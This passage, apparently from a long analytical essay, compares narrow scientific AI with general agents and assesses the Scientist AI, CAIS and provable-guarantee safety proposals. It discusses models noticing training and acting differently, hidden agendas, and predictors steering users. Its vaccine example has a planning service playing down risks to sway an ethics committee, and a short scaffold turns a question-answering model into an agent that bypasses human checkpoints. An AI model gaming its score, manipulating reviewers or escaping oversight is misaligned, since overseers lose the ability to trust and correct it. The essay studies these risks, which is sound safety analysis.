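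General agents have begun to attempt the same task. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, 2026) gave coding agents a fixed time to predict structures from sequences. According to a machine-written summary of the paper, the agents did reasonably well when they could consult databases of sequences and structures, and much worse when they could not. This weakens the result considerably, because an agent with a database may find a similar protein that biologists have already measured. The agents were also barely better than chance at choosing between their own attempts. EnsembleFold depends on making that choice well, and its team also ranked first at estimating the accuracy of predicted structures.

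Specialised models are also still improving as they get more data. Drug companies hold many structures of proteins bound to possible medicines and keep most of them secret. Inc. Russia describes an experiment in which five companies trained a shared model, OpenFold3, without showing one another their structures. Each company trained it on its own computers and shared only the changes to the model's weights. After training on 20,167 private structures, OpenFold3 made highly accurate predictions for more than half of 1,056 test cases, compared with about a third for the version without that data and about 40% for Boltz-2, a rival open model. Nobody has yet peer-reviewed the work, and outside scientists cannot freely test the model.

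Companies will pay for narrow models this useful. Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models* reports that drug firms have helped fund OpenFold's computing, which cost millions of dollars, because they did not want to depend on Google. Google DeepMind had at first withheld AlphaFold 3's weights, partly because its parent company wanted to discover drugs commercially.

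The comparison is less clear in protein design, where the aim is to make a new protein, called a binder, that sticks to a chosen target. Biohub (2026), a research organisation, released a specialised model trained on about 2.8 billion protein sequences. Biohub's researchers used a companion program to design binders for five targets in cancer and immunology, and say the computer search took days. Three months later, Anthropic said its general Claude models had designed small proteins that worked against 14 of 15 targets, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* (2026). Both developers were reporting their own results, on different targets. The Claude result also would not settle whether general models have overtaken specialised ones, because a general agent can call specialised design programs while it works.

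Weather forecasting resembles protein prediction. GraphCast, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, learned from 39 years of weather records. It beat the leading conventional forecast on 90% of 1,380 measures, such as temperature or wind at a given height and number of days ahead. GenCast, published in 2024, produces a range of possible forecasts and beat the European weather centre's equivalent on about 97% of measures. Since February 2025, the centre has run its own learned model alongside its physics simulation. Specialised AI competes with physics simulations in this field. Language models have hardly competed, because a forecast turns millions of measurements on a grid into millions of others and written text adds little.

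### Program search and mathematics

General models have made more progress on problems whose answer is a program or a proof. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses general language models to suggest changes to code. An ordinary program then runs and scores each new version, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. The method works only on problems whose solutions a computer can score.

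AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices (grids) of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where a method from 1969 needed 49. DeepMind had earlier built AlphaTensor specifically to find such methods, but for matrices of this size it beat the 1969 count only in a restricted arithmetic whose only numbers are 0 and 1. A general model inside a narrow search therefore outperformed a specialised system at the task that system was built for. People still use AlphaEvolve much as they would a tool. They choose the problem, write the scoring program, and can read the resulting code before running it.

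General models have overtaken specialised ones in competition mathematics. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, DeepMind's specialised systems AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. AlphaProof wrote its proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. People had to translate the questions into formal language first, and the systems spent up to three days on some of them. In 2025, general reasoning models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35, enough for gold. They read the questions in ordinary English and finished within the students' time limit.

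General models soon moved beyond school contests. In July 2025, when the research organisation Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level maths problems, the best model solved about 5% of them. In September 2026, OpenAI's general flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 97.6% on a corrected version, or 42 of 43 problems, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). FrontierMath checks final answers and not the reasoning behind them, so a high score does not prove that a model can write a sound proof.

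Better evidence on proofs came in the autumn. In October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the distribution of prime numbers. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematics library ran the proof through several independent checkers and certified it a day after its release. Their certificate covers the classical hypothesis but not the more general version that Alpöge also claims to have proved.

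Alpöge contributed to the mathematics himself. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* describes how he started from a 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler area. That proof uses a technique from calculus that fails for whole numbers. Alpöge says he found a chain of transformations to replace it, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. He admits he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude contributed. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Oxford mathematician James Maynard noted that no human fully understands the proof yet. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, has not decided whether to pay.

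Specialised provers have produced nothing comparable. But the proof is also a success for a very narrow program, Lean's checker. The first version was about 17 million lines long, far more than any referee could read, and without the checker few mathematicians would have had reason to believe it. Zvi reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten it to 76,000 lines.

This record weakens the case for narrow systems more than the case for tools. Alpöge chose the problem and the approach, and a proof has no effect until somebody uses it. A developer could let mathematicians use a general model in this way and still withhold general agents, but it would lose the extra protection that a narrow model provides.

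### The disputed enzyme discovery

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* made a stronger claim for agents, announcing that Claude had made a biological discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that scientists have adapted for editing genes.

Anthropic's biologists gave Claude five examples of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, and asked it to look for interesting new ones. About 950 agents worked for 21 hours. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, they found more than 200,000 genes for such enzymes and picked out 20 for a closer look. One agent spotted a repeating stretch of DNA beside an unusual reverse transcriptase gene in viruses that infect bacteria.

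*Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, a technical report by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, explains why a general model might be useful for searching genomes. Ordinary search software sorts its finds by features its programmers chose in advance, so it misses features nobody expected. A biologist might notice them but cannot read billions of sequences. The agents' transcripts show Claude examining the DNA directly and recognising the repeats as odd.

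A few days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his group had studied the same enzymes for four years. He had used Claude for much of that work and had given it drafts of his dissertation and an unpublished paper. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports his worry that Anthropic had trained later models on this material. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts and that its biologists could not see them. It also said it knew of no earlier publication describing the system.

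Nobody has shown that Mestre's work reached the model. He told CNN he now thinks it more plausible that the search relied on more prior knowledge and human direction than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests. In Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, which carries the CNN report, the biologist Ilya Finkelstein counts four senior molecular biologists among the six authors and says such agents are very good at "grunt work" when experts direct them. Others pointed out that the CRISPR-like system's function is still unknown and that nobody has shown it can edit genes.

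Mestre's account supports the plan in one respect. He first came across the enzymes in 2022, a year before Anthropic released Claude, so a person with ordinary software could find them. He says he and his colleagues had also identified the repeats more than a year before Anthropic's announcement, when he was using Claude as an assistant. If he is right, the agents' main contribution was speed. Anthropic estimates that an experienced scientist would need weeks or months for the analysis the agents did in 21 hours. Scientists may often be able to wait that long, though a company racing a rival to a patent may not. A discovery that no human group had already made would be much better evidence of what agents add.

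### What favours each kind of model

Specialised models do best where scientists already have many worked examples and can score every answer. A protein predictor can learn from more than 200,000 measured structures in a public archive, and scientists can compare each weather forecast with what happened. In the drug-binding experiment, one participant estimated that the public archive contains only about 10,000 structures of proteins with drug-like molecules. The open models did poorly with so few, and another 20,000 made a large difference.

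General models overtook the specialists in mathematics even though Lean can judge a proof perfectly, so a reliable score is not enough by itself to keep specialised models ahead. The likely reason is that a checker can verify a finished proof but doesn't supply ideas for finding one. Those ideas may come from any branch of mathematics, and most of what people know about them is in ordinary prose, which only general models have been trained on. Developers can also train general models against the checker, so it no longer gives the specialists an advantage. The enzyme search in biology was similarly open-ended, because nobody could write down beforehand what an "interesting" gene would look like.

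This suggests that the balance between specialised and general models in a science depends on where its difficulty lies. Predicting the next protein structure is a well-defined problem with plenty of data, while deciding which protein to study is not. For the second kind of problem, Michaud and colleagues leave open whether a general model relies on a large collection of separate skills or a single method of reasoning. If the skills are separate, developers should eventually be able to extract the ones they want, but if there is a single method, narrow systems may never match general models at tasks that need it. The entangled skills in their networks don't settle the question, because separate skills can share neurons.

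*Engineering the future*, a chapter of Aguirre's essay *Keep The Future Human*, concedes that narrow systems may have weaknesses in unusual cases that an opponent can exploit. A moderately broad model might be more robust, but each increase in breadth makes it more useful as the core of an agent.

### General agents with specialised instruments

Laboratories no longer have to choose between general and specialised models. Anthropic's Claude Science combines a general agent with more than 60 scientific databases and connectors (links to outside programs and data). According to R&D World, a coordinating agent hands tasks to specialist sub-agents, and another agent checks citations and calculations. Anthropic's *Claude Science (beta)* product page also advertises connections to other companies' analysis software and to a collection of more than 500,000 genetic and medical records. OpenAI, Microsoft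 and Google DeepMind have recently released similar products.

Combining specialised and general models makes both more valuable. A biologist who cannot install or run a protein predictor can ask a general model to do it, and a coding agent that predicts protein structures poorly on its own could call AlphaFold and get a good structure in minutes.

Each new narrow system increases what a general agent could do for its owner when agents can use such systems as instruments, although supporters of the plan usually present narrow systems as a substitute for agents. A scientist with a chatbot can use the same instruments and approve each step herself, which preserves much of the benefit, but she cannot follow 950 lines of enquiry at once. Better narrow models could therefore make tools more valuable and still widen the gap in value between agents and tools in fields where progress depends on running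 many searches.

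## Systems that answer questions without pursuing goals

Where a science needs broad knowledge, a developer could train a general system and try to keep it from having goals. Running a chatbot without an agent scaffold may not be enough. The chatbot has learned to continue text written by people with aims of their own, and developers have also trained it to give answers that human raters like. It may therefore have learned to please or steer its reader, which it can do through text alone.

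Bostrom's oracle, which only answers questions, has the same weakness. People act on an oracle's answers, so an oracle with goals could pursue them by choosing what to say. Early work on oracles mostly assumed a superintelligence already existed and asked how to contain it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes a "Scientist AI" that would have no goals. It is modelled on an idealised scientist who wants to understand the world and has no stake in how things turn out.

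### From theories to probabilities

A Scientist AI has two parts. The first, the world model, produces theories that explain the data through causes and effects. It writes them as statements in ordinary or formal language, so that people can read them. Each theory T gets a weight that depends on its length and on how well it explains the data D:

P(T | D) ∝ 2<sup>−L(T)</sup> × P(D | T)

L(T) is the number of bits needed to write the theory down, so each extra bit halves the theory's weight. P(D | T) is the probability of seeing the data if the theory is true.

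The second part, the inference machine, takes a question and a possible answer and returns the probability that the answer is right. In principle, it calculates this probability under every theory and averages the results using each theory's weight. Nobody could list all the theories, so a neural network learns to approximate the average, partly by training on imaginary cases that the world model generates. Bengio and colleagues compare this with the game of Go, whose rules fit on a page even though playing well takes a large network. They expect that the theories, like the rules, can be learned from fairly little data.

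Averaging over theories should make the system cautious. Ordinary training doesn't reward a network for considering several explanations that fit its data equally well, so it may settle on one and answer with too much confidence. But the average includes only the theories the world model has found. Bengio and colleagues liken the search to finding every mountain in the world with nothing but an altimeter. They would start the system with all existing scientific theories, but that doesn't help with a danger no scientist has thought of.

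The training data also need careful labelling. If a company stated on some date that its product is safe, the data record only that the company made the statement, as *AI Safety* (2026) explains. The system separately estimates from all the evidence whether the product is safe. This is meant to stop it from repeating whatever people usually say.

### Checking a proposed action

Suppose a coding agent proposes a software patch for a hospital's server, and the hospital wants to know whether installing it could cut off access to patient records.

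One theory is that the patch repairs a fault and does nothing else. Another is that it also conflicts with the records database. The second theory takes three more bits to write down, so it starts with an eighth of the first's weight. During testing, the database restarted twice without warning. That would happen 5% of the time under the first theory and 40% under the second, which is eight times as often, so the two theories end up with equal weight.

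If the chance of losing access is 1% under the first theory and 40% under the second, the Scientist AI reports the average, 20.5%. A system that had settled on the first theory would report 1%.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule for using such estimates. The rule compares the log-odds of harm, ln(p / (1 − p)), with and without the proposed step, and blocks the step if the increase reaches a threshold. If the unrepaired fault already carries a 2% chance of losing access, installing the patch raises the log-odds by about 2.5, which multiplies the odds of harm by nearly 13. With a threshold of 1, the software around the Scientist AI would block the patch. A system that relied only on the first theory would allow it, because that theory puts the risk with the patch at 1%, below the 2% risk without it.

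The hospital still has to define the harm, including whether a ten-minute outage counts as losing access. The 2025 paper's approach is to consider several readings of a safety rule and block any action that plausibly breaks one of them. This is prudent, but it may also block a lot of useful work.

Small risks can also accumulate. If the threshold allowed each action to add 0.1 to the log-odds of harm, and these effects added up, fifty permitted actions would multiply the odds by almost 150. The 2026 paper acknowledges that limiting single steps does not by itself limit the total risk, and leaves the choice of a budgeting method to future work.

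### The ingredients of agency

Bengio and colleagues hold that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, affordances and goal-directedness, each of which comes in degrees. Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it. Affordances are the actions available to a system. A person with locked-in syndrome may be highly intelligent but has no affordances. Goal-directedness means preferring one outcome to another when the evidence favours neither. A chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. A program that sorts photographs into cats and dogs is not goal-directed if it only learns the right probability for each, but it would have a slight preference if its programmers counted mistakes about cats twice as heavily as mistakes about dogs.

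Narrow systems limit intelligence to one domain. The Scientist AI keeps intelligence broad but tries to eliminate goal-directedness. It also sharply reduces affordances, the ways a system can act on the world, because it can only report a probability. Bengio and colleagues argue that removing intelligence, goal-directedness or affordances would prevent most loss of control, and they restrict the last two in case one restriction fails.

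Limiting a Scientist AI to answering questions is a weaker safeguard than building it without goals. A trusted system would still have large indirect effects, because its answers can lead a government to evacuate a city or attack a neighbour. The design therefore depends mainly on the absence of goals, which nobody can confirm from the outputs alone.

### What LawZero has built and tested

LawZero, the non-profit organisation that Bengio founded in 2025, is developing the Scientist AI. Its published work so far contains more theory than testing. In one experiment, Damiano Fornasiere and colleagues at LawZero switched off some of the internal values of ordinary language models, or added random noise to them, while the models processed a chosen sentence. They then asked the models which sentence they had disturbed. Models from three families, with 8 to 32 billion parameters (adjustable numbers),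 easily found the sentence, often with perfect accuracy. The models could also learn from examples in the prompt to tell the two kinds of disturbance apart.

Developers sometimes switch off values in this way during training, so the result raises the possibility that a model could notice when it is in training and behave differently at other times. This is a reason to worry about ordinary language models, but it is not a test of the Scientist AI, which is supposed to have no motive for behaving differently.

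Bengio and colleagues originally planned to fine-tune an existing language model in the short term to estimate the risks of other systems' actions, and to train both parts from scratch in the long term. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) also describes the long-term plan in its survey of safety methods. Training from scratch avoids the habits that language models pick up from people, but loses the large head start an existing model provides. The 2025 paper says that researchers had tried its main training method only on short theories in particular fields, with networks far smaller than the leading models. It also says that systems that have to learn a world model have generally performed worse than those that start with the rules, such as Go programs.

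The 2026 paper calls the question-answering system the Predictor and adds an Explainer, which proposes intermediate statements much as a mathematician sketches a proof. The Predictor estimates the probability of each one. The paper specifies what the labelling of training data must achieve but gives no complete procedure for it. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that the chip maker Nvidia had donated computing for training and evaluating "core components" at scale. The full system was therefore still in development that summer, and the case for its safety rested on argument.

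The main argument is a theorem that the probability of training a dangerous Predictor is at most C × R. If randomly initialised networks are sorted into groups with similar training error, R is the largest share of dangerous networks in any group, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. The theorem follows in a few lines of algebra from the assumption that such a C exists. The strength of the argument depends almost entirely on whether C and R are small, and Bengio and colleagues say that neither can be computed directly in practice.

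The paper illustrates why R might be small with a Predictor that monitors a mental-health chatbot. To let the chatbot seriously harm 100 users over 100 important turns of conversation each, the Predictor would have to make 10,000 mistakes in the same direction. If each mistake had an independent 1% chance, the chance of making them all would be 10<sup>−20,000</sup>. The theorem does not assume independence, and the paper offers the figure only to give a sense of scale. But the figure is misleading even as a guide to scale, because one false belief, such as that flattery is harmless, could cause most of the mistakes together. The probability could then be closer to 1% than to 10<sup>−20,000</sup>.

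Researchers could test part of this by training many Predictors and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar error. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none would not prove it, because the search might have missed them.

### Dangerous plans from a system without goals

The theorem concerns goals that arise inside the Predictor, but Yudkowsky's 2012 reply to Karnofsky raised a problem that arises even if the system has no goals. A powerful planner searches through far more plans than a person could consider and displays the one that scores best. That plan can be dangerous because the person who has to approve it cannot follow why it works or foresee its side effects. A driver can judge a route from Google Maps at a glance, but a plan to cure a disease might have thousands of steps. To warn the user about the right consequences, the program would need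 to identify which ones people care about.

Bengio and colleagues have a partial answer. A user can ask the Scientist AI to justify its conclusion, then to justify each step of the justification, and separately to estimate how likely the plan is to cause harm. This is much better than a bare plan, but it works less well if someone searches through huge numbers of plans for one that looks both effective and safe. Suppose the harm estimate incorrectly rates one dangerous plan in 10,000 as safe. A search that considers a million dangerous plans will then find about 100 that look safe, and some may look more effective than any plan that really is safe. The 2025 paper describes a similar problem, in which a search finds "false treasures" that exist only in the model, and relies on averaging over theories to reduce it.

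Someone also has to define the harm. The 2026 paper acknowledges that a definition able to withstand strong optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. It argues that an imperfect definition is enough, because the Predictor never learns to pursue or avoid the harm and so the definition affects only which outputs the software blocks. This is convincing when a scientist checks a handful of proposals, but less so for an automated search, which will tend to find harms that the definition left out.

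Stuart Armstrong, a researcher who had worked on oracles with Bostrom, argued in 2014 that for many goals, the best plan a tool could find is to turn the tool itself into an agent that pursues the goal. When someone asks a tool for the best way to reach a goal with the resources they have, the tool is one of those resources, and possibly the most valuable one.

Suppose a company asked a Scientist AI which of ten strategies was most likely to beat its competitors, and one of them was to build a general agent. The Scientist AI would not have the goal of becoming an agent, so it would have no reason to exaggerate the merits of that strategy, but it might well rank it first anyway. Removing the tool's goals does not answer Armstrong's argument, because the argument needs only the user's goals. If the Scientist AI were accurate, its answers would show its owner how large the value gap was.

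The Scientist AI would also be easy to convert into an agent. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a user could do this with a loop like Tallinn's, and they propose having a second copy of the system refuse dangerous requests. That could restrain customers who reach the system over the internet, but anyone who had the model's weights could run it without the check. Bengio and colleagues accept that no technical measure is sufficient and that laws and treaties would have to help.

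### Predictions that change what they predict

People act on forecasts, and their actions may change the outcome. Suppose a Scientist AI publishes the probability that a bank will fail this month. If it announces 5%, customers leave their money where it is, and the chance of failure really is 5%. If it announces 90%, they rush to withdraw their money, and the chance really is 90%. Either forecast would be accurate, so the system cannot choose between them on accuracy, and one with hidden preferences could choose the forecast it preferred without saying anything false.

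The 2025 paper suggests asking what would happen if nobody saw the answer, for example because someone deleted it immediately. This leaves only one correct forecast, but it describes a world where nobody reads it. That is fine for predicting an eclipse, but less useful for a bank regulator who intends to publish the forecast, because publication could change the outcome.

The 2026 paper lets the Predictor model the effects of publishing each possible forecast. If several would come true if published, the surrounding software chooses between them by an explicit rule that people can audit, such as preferring the one with the lowest risk of harm. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) proposes returning a set of answers instead of picking one. Both methods take the choice away from the Predictor, which is an improvement, but with an explicit rule someone still has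 to make it. Nearly everyone would prefer the bank to survive, but if a forecast could tip an election towards either candidate, the rule would in effect decide the winner.

### How goals might return

In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues discuss several ways agency could return. The most obvious is that a system rewarded for accurate forecasts might learn to make the world more predictable. They propose training it only on a fixed body of data, so that during training its score can improve only through changes to its parameters and not through anything it does to the outside world.

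The 2026 paper calls this consequence-invariant training. Developers may train the Predictor to forecast the effects of actions, including its own answers, but must never select a Predictor because of the effects its answers had. They therefore may not choose between two versions by how well each performed after release, though they can add later observations to the data for a new round of training. The selection rule is demanding for companies, which routinely keep the version customers like better.

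The formal condition excludes steering only where the world has suitable symmetries, as a toy example in the 2026 paper shows. A marker moves left or right along a number line at random, and each published prediction slightly changes the odds of the next step. The prior does not distinguish left from right, so a consequence-invariant Predictor has to treat mirror-image situations alike. It cannot pull the marker towards +5 from every starting point, because it would have to pull equally hard towards −5. But it could pull the marker towards 0, which is its own mirror image. The paper does not analyse how many real situations have suitable symmetries.

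Goals could also enter through badly posed questions. If a question assumes something impossible, probability theory does not define an answer. Every answer then fits the training objective equally well, and a hidden preference could determine which one the system gives. The surrounding software should refuse questions whose assumptions have almost no chance of being true. Memory is another route, since a system needs a lasting record to pursue a goal over time. The Scientist AI keeps no record between questions, but a user could supply one by including earlier answers in each new question.

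A theory in the world model might contain a hidden agenda. Bengio and colleagues reply that an agenda takes extra bits to describe. Ten extra bits would make a theory 1,024 times less probable before any data are considered, and an elaborate plan would need many more. Planning would also use computing that the network needs for accurate predictions. Both points count against a hidden agenda, but a good world model already has to describe people and organisations with agendas, so adding a harmful one may take fewer extra bits than the argument suggests. Bengio and colleagues say that this threat needs more research.

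Nate Soares and Yudkowsky argue more generally in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that to succeed at a long, hard task, a system has to keep track of what it is trying to achieve, notice obstacles and find ways around them. In their view, training that rewards success strengthens whatever produces this behaviour, so developers who train for enough competence may get goal-directed systems whether they want them or not.

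The Scientist AI differs substantially from an agent because its training does not reward finishing tasks in the world. A system can predict how a general would win a war without trying to win it. But answering a hard question can itself be a long task. The Explainer has to work out which intermediate statements are worth considering, and the 2025 paper proposes training it to favour short explanations that reduce uncertainty. To do this very well, it would have to persist through dead ends, as a mathematician does when looking for a proof.

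The disagreement is about whether this persistence would stay within reasoning. Bengio and colleagues think it would, because training never gives the system a reason to pursue any outcome in the world. Soares and Yudkowsky's argument suggests that a general skill at overcoming obstacles might extend beyond reasoning. A Predictor that solved research-level problems and showed no sign of steering its users would be good evidence for Bengio's side, though a system hiding its goals would look the same. The 2026 paper acknowledges that it only partly solves this problem. The Explainer must put its reasons into words, and training penalises reasons that do not support the conclusion, but the network may hold beliefs that it cannot express as statements.

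### Experiments, forecasts and supervision

If it worked, a Scientist AI could propose the experiments most likely to distinguish between its theories. Doing so requires no goal beyond reducing uncertainty. In the hospital example, the staff could run the patch under heavy load on a copy of the server. Suppose the database would restart 10% of the time under the harmless theory and 90% of the time under the harmful one. The test would yield about 0.53 bits of information on average, out of the one bit needed to decide between two equally likely theories. If a restart were equally likely under both theories, the test would yield no information.

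If the database did not restart, the probability of the harmful theory would fall from 50% to 10%, and the estimated chance of losing access would fall from 20.5% to 4.9%. The increase in log-odds would then be about 0.93, just under the threshold, so the hospital could install the patch.

Bengio and colleagues propose training a separate network to suggest experiments in this way. A safety check would reject dangerous experiments, and people would carry out the rest. This would cover much of what scientists want from AI, including some of the open-ended work that narrow models do badly. The network would not identify which questions matter, because an experiment can be highly informative about something trivial. A scientist would still choose the question, which suits the plan, and would still have to wait for laboratory results.

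These systems would also suit forecasting. Governments and companies could use them to compare the likely effects of several policies, and the systems would report low confidence when the evidence was poor. The bank example shows that users would need rules for publishing the results.

Vetting other systems' actions, as in the hospital example, fits the plan poorly because it assumes that somebody has built agents. The plan could use vetting for the narrow agents it permits, such as self-driving cars and laboratory robots. Bengio and colleagues also intend it for general agents, which they expect others may build despite the risks, and they say the supervising system must be at least as capable as the agent it checks. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) objects that it is then unclear why anyone would use the untrusted agent. A supporter of the plan would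 agree and have people act on the Scientist AI's advice instead, but a company that wanted the work done without people would probably keep the agent.

Vetting is also the use closest to existing technology, since a fine-tuned language model could do a rough version of it. Developers may therefore have a supervisor for general agents well before they have a Scientist AI that could replace those agents. The supervisor would make the agents safer and give developers a better excuse to build them.

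## Many bounded services in place of one agent

A developer can also reach broad capability by combining many systems, none of which is a general agent. Biologists, chemists and statisticians together produce vaccines that none of them could produce alone, and AI systems with limited jobs might combine their work in the same way. In his 2019 report, Drexler called this arrangement Comprehensive AI Services, or CAIS.

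A service is a system that performs some task for a person or another system. The services most useful to the plan are bounded: each performs one task within a fixed budget of time and computing, returns a defined output, and stops. A translation program, for example, receives a text and returns a text. The services are comprehensive if they eventually cover nearly every task, including making new services. Drexler (2019) says in a set of workshop slides, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, that this comprehensiveness, the "C" in CAIS, provides the generality that the "G" stands for in AGI (artificial general intelligence).

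### General capability without a general agent

Drexler argues that general capability can lie in the process of developing AI systems rather than in any one product. The ability to learn and the ability to perform tasks go together in a person, but a developer can separate them by training a model, freezing it and selling the frozen copy, which no longer learns. An organisation that could quickly build a system for any task could do whatever a general agent could do, even if each of its systems did only one job.

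Some services would discuss a request with the customer and propose designs. Others would assemble and train the components, test the result and collect feedback after release. These are tasks too, so AI can take over more of them. Better development services can then build still better ones without any system rewriting itself.

Drexler expects pressure to take people out of this research loop. He distinguishes participating in the research from guiding it, by setting objectives and judging results, and from monitoring it for danger. Only participation slows the loop down, so he thinks a developer could automate the research and still have people guide and monitor it. That is reasonable while the loop produces only algorithms and components that affect nobody until someone deploys them. However, the more of the research a developer automates, the less its staff will understand the components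 they have to judge.

His case that the individual services would be safe rests on their budgets. A developer might train a service to maximise a score such as

score = quality of the output − c × resources used

where c is the price the developer puts on computing. Seizing more computers would lower the score unless it improved the output by more than it cost. Nothing after delivery counts, so the service would also gain nothing by preserving itself. Stronger optimisation should make a service stick more closely to its task, and Drexler says well-optimised components would have "no spare time to daydream about world domination".

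This describes what training rewards, which may differ from what the model learns. The pressure removes off-task activity only if that activity worsens something the developer measures. A small toxicity predictor has little capacity for anything beyond its task, but a large language model has plenty, and a harmful behavior that used almost no extra compute could survive training.

Drexler also argues that general agents would offer their owners nothing that services could not. But he thinks people will probably build them anyway "unless actively prevented", because so many want to realise the dream of AGI.

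### A vaccine designed by four services

Suppose a health agency wants a vaccine against a new respiratory virus. The table shows how it could divide the work, with invented limits.

| Service | What it receives | When it stops | What a person then decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literature review | The virus's genome and a read-only copy of published research | After four hours, with up to 20 possible target proteins and the evidence for each | An immunologist picks the target |
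| Candidate design | The shape of the chosen protein | After 1,000 hours of processor time, with 100 designs | A manufacturing expert keeps the 30 that a factory could make |
| Toxicity prediction | The 30 designs and past safety data | After one estimate of harm for each design | A toxicologist picks five for laboratory and animal tests |
| Trial plan | The test results and the rules for trials | After three draft plans, with doses and numbers of volunteers | A regulator and an ethics committee approve one plan or none |

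People also decide at the start that they want the vaccine, and at the end whether to release it. No service sends its output straight to the next. If the toxicity predictor rates all 30 designs as dangerous, it reports this and stops, and a person decides whether to try another target. An agent assigned to produce a vaccine would make that decision itself, and it might relax the safety threshold.

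Drexler discusses a similar case from Soares, who warned that a superintelligent system told to cure cancer might steal resources or kidnap people for experiments. Drexler replies that cancer research already consists of many separate jobs, so nobody needs to hand it over as a single task. Laws and institutions also require human oversight of clinical work, which makes the oversight part of the job.

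The agency could add services that look for errors in the output of others. A second toxicity predictor, trained by another developer on different data, could check the first one's predictions, and another service could review the trial plans for flaws.

The agency would also have to score the planning service carefully. Suppose plan A would prevent 1,000 deaths but has a 30% chance of approval, while plan B would prevent 600 and has a 90% chance. If the agency scores plans by the deaths they can be expected to prevent, A gets 300 and B gets 540. The service could raise A's score to 900 by playing down A's risks until the committee was as likely to approve it as B. Drexler would instead score each plan as if the committee had approved it. A then gets 1,000 and B gets 600 however persuasive the text is, so the service gains nothing from manipulating the committee. He doubts that competition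 will favour such scoring, since developers who compete for users will do better with advice that people like.

The chain would also be useful to someone designing a weapon. Drexler accepts that services can empower bad actors, and suggests monitoring which services a task uses. A system that organises food production would reasonably use services for preparing and delivering food, but a request about making neurotoxins should trigger a warning.

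### Putting a number on failure

In *Keep The Future Human*, Aguirre proposes letting an AI system act by itself only within guaranteed limits. He defines a guarantee as a numerical probability for some event, together with a reason to believe the number. Engineers already publish such figures, including the average time between failures, for other dangerous machines.

Suppose that in the vaccine chain, the toxicity predictor misses 5% of harmful designs and the animal tests miss 10%. If the errors are independent, a harmful design has a 0.5% chance of passing both. But if the predictor learned mostly from animal data, it may miss the same human-only reactions that the animal tests miss, and the chance could be as high as 5%. Both figures are consistent with the measured error rates, so the agency could not claim 0.5% until it had evidence that the errors were independent.

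Testing can estimate how often a service fails, but showing that failures are very rare takes many tests. To be 95% confident that a service fails less than once in 10,000 uses, a developer needs about 30,000 tests without a failure. The tests must also resemble real use, which is hard to arrange for a new virus.

Aguirre hopes that mathematical proof can do better. The wrapper, the ordinary software around a model, is the easiest part to prove things about. A developer might prove that the wrapper always stops the design service when its budget runs out and never connects it to the internet. Such a proof would protect the boundaries of the chain whatever the model did, though it would not show that the designs were safe.

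A more ambitious proposal is to check the outputs themselves. Engineers would write a formal specification of what must not happen and a mathematical model of the part of the world that the output affects. An AI system would have to supply a proof that, according to the model, its output meets the specification with at least a stated probability. A small, trusted program would check the proof and block any output without a valid one. Safeguarded AI, a programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), took up this approach and aimed to show that it had commercial value. Commercial success would give companies a reason to want guarantees even where no law required them.

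The resulting guarantee has three parts:

P(harm) ≤ ε + P(the model of the world is wrong) + P(the specification omits the harm)

The proof establishes only ε, the risk that remains if the model and specification are right. For delivering the vaccine, the other two terms could be small. Engineers understand freezers and lorries well, and "no dose gets warmer than −60°C" is easy to specify. Nobody has a comparably good model of the human immune system, so a proof that the vaccine itself was safe would give much less assurance. Aguirre hopes that AI-powered proof software will be able to handle much more complex programs, but better proofs would reduce only ε.

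### A short program turns answers into actions

A developer can prove things about its own wrapper around a model, but someone else can write a different one. A wrapper that turns a question-answering model into an agent can be very short. It keeps a file containing the goal and a record of everything done so far. On each pass, it sends the file to the model and asks for the next action, such as a search, a command or an email, in a form that software can read. It carries out the action, adds the result to the file and repeats until the model returns a message that the goal is complete.

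The model still only turns text into text, but the file gives it a memory between questions and the program gives it ways to act. In the vaccine chain, a scaffold could ask the literature-review model which target to choose, pass the answer to the design service, and then ask which designs to test. The scaffold would replace the immunologist, the manufacturing expert and the toxicologist without anyone retraining a model.

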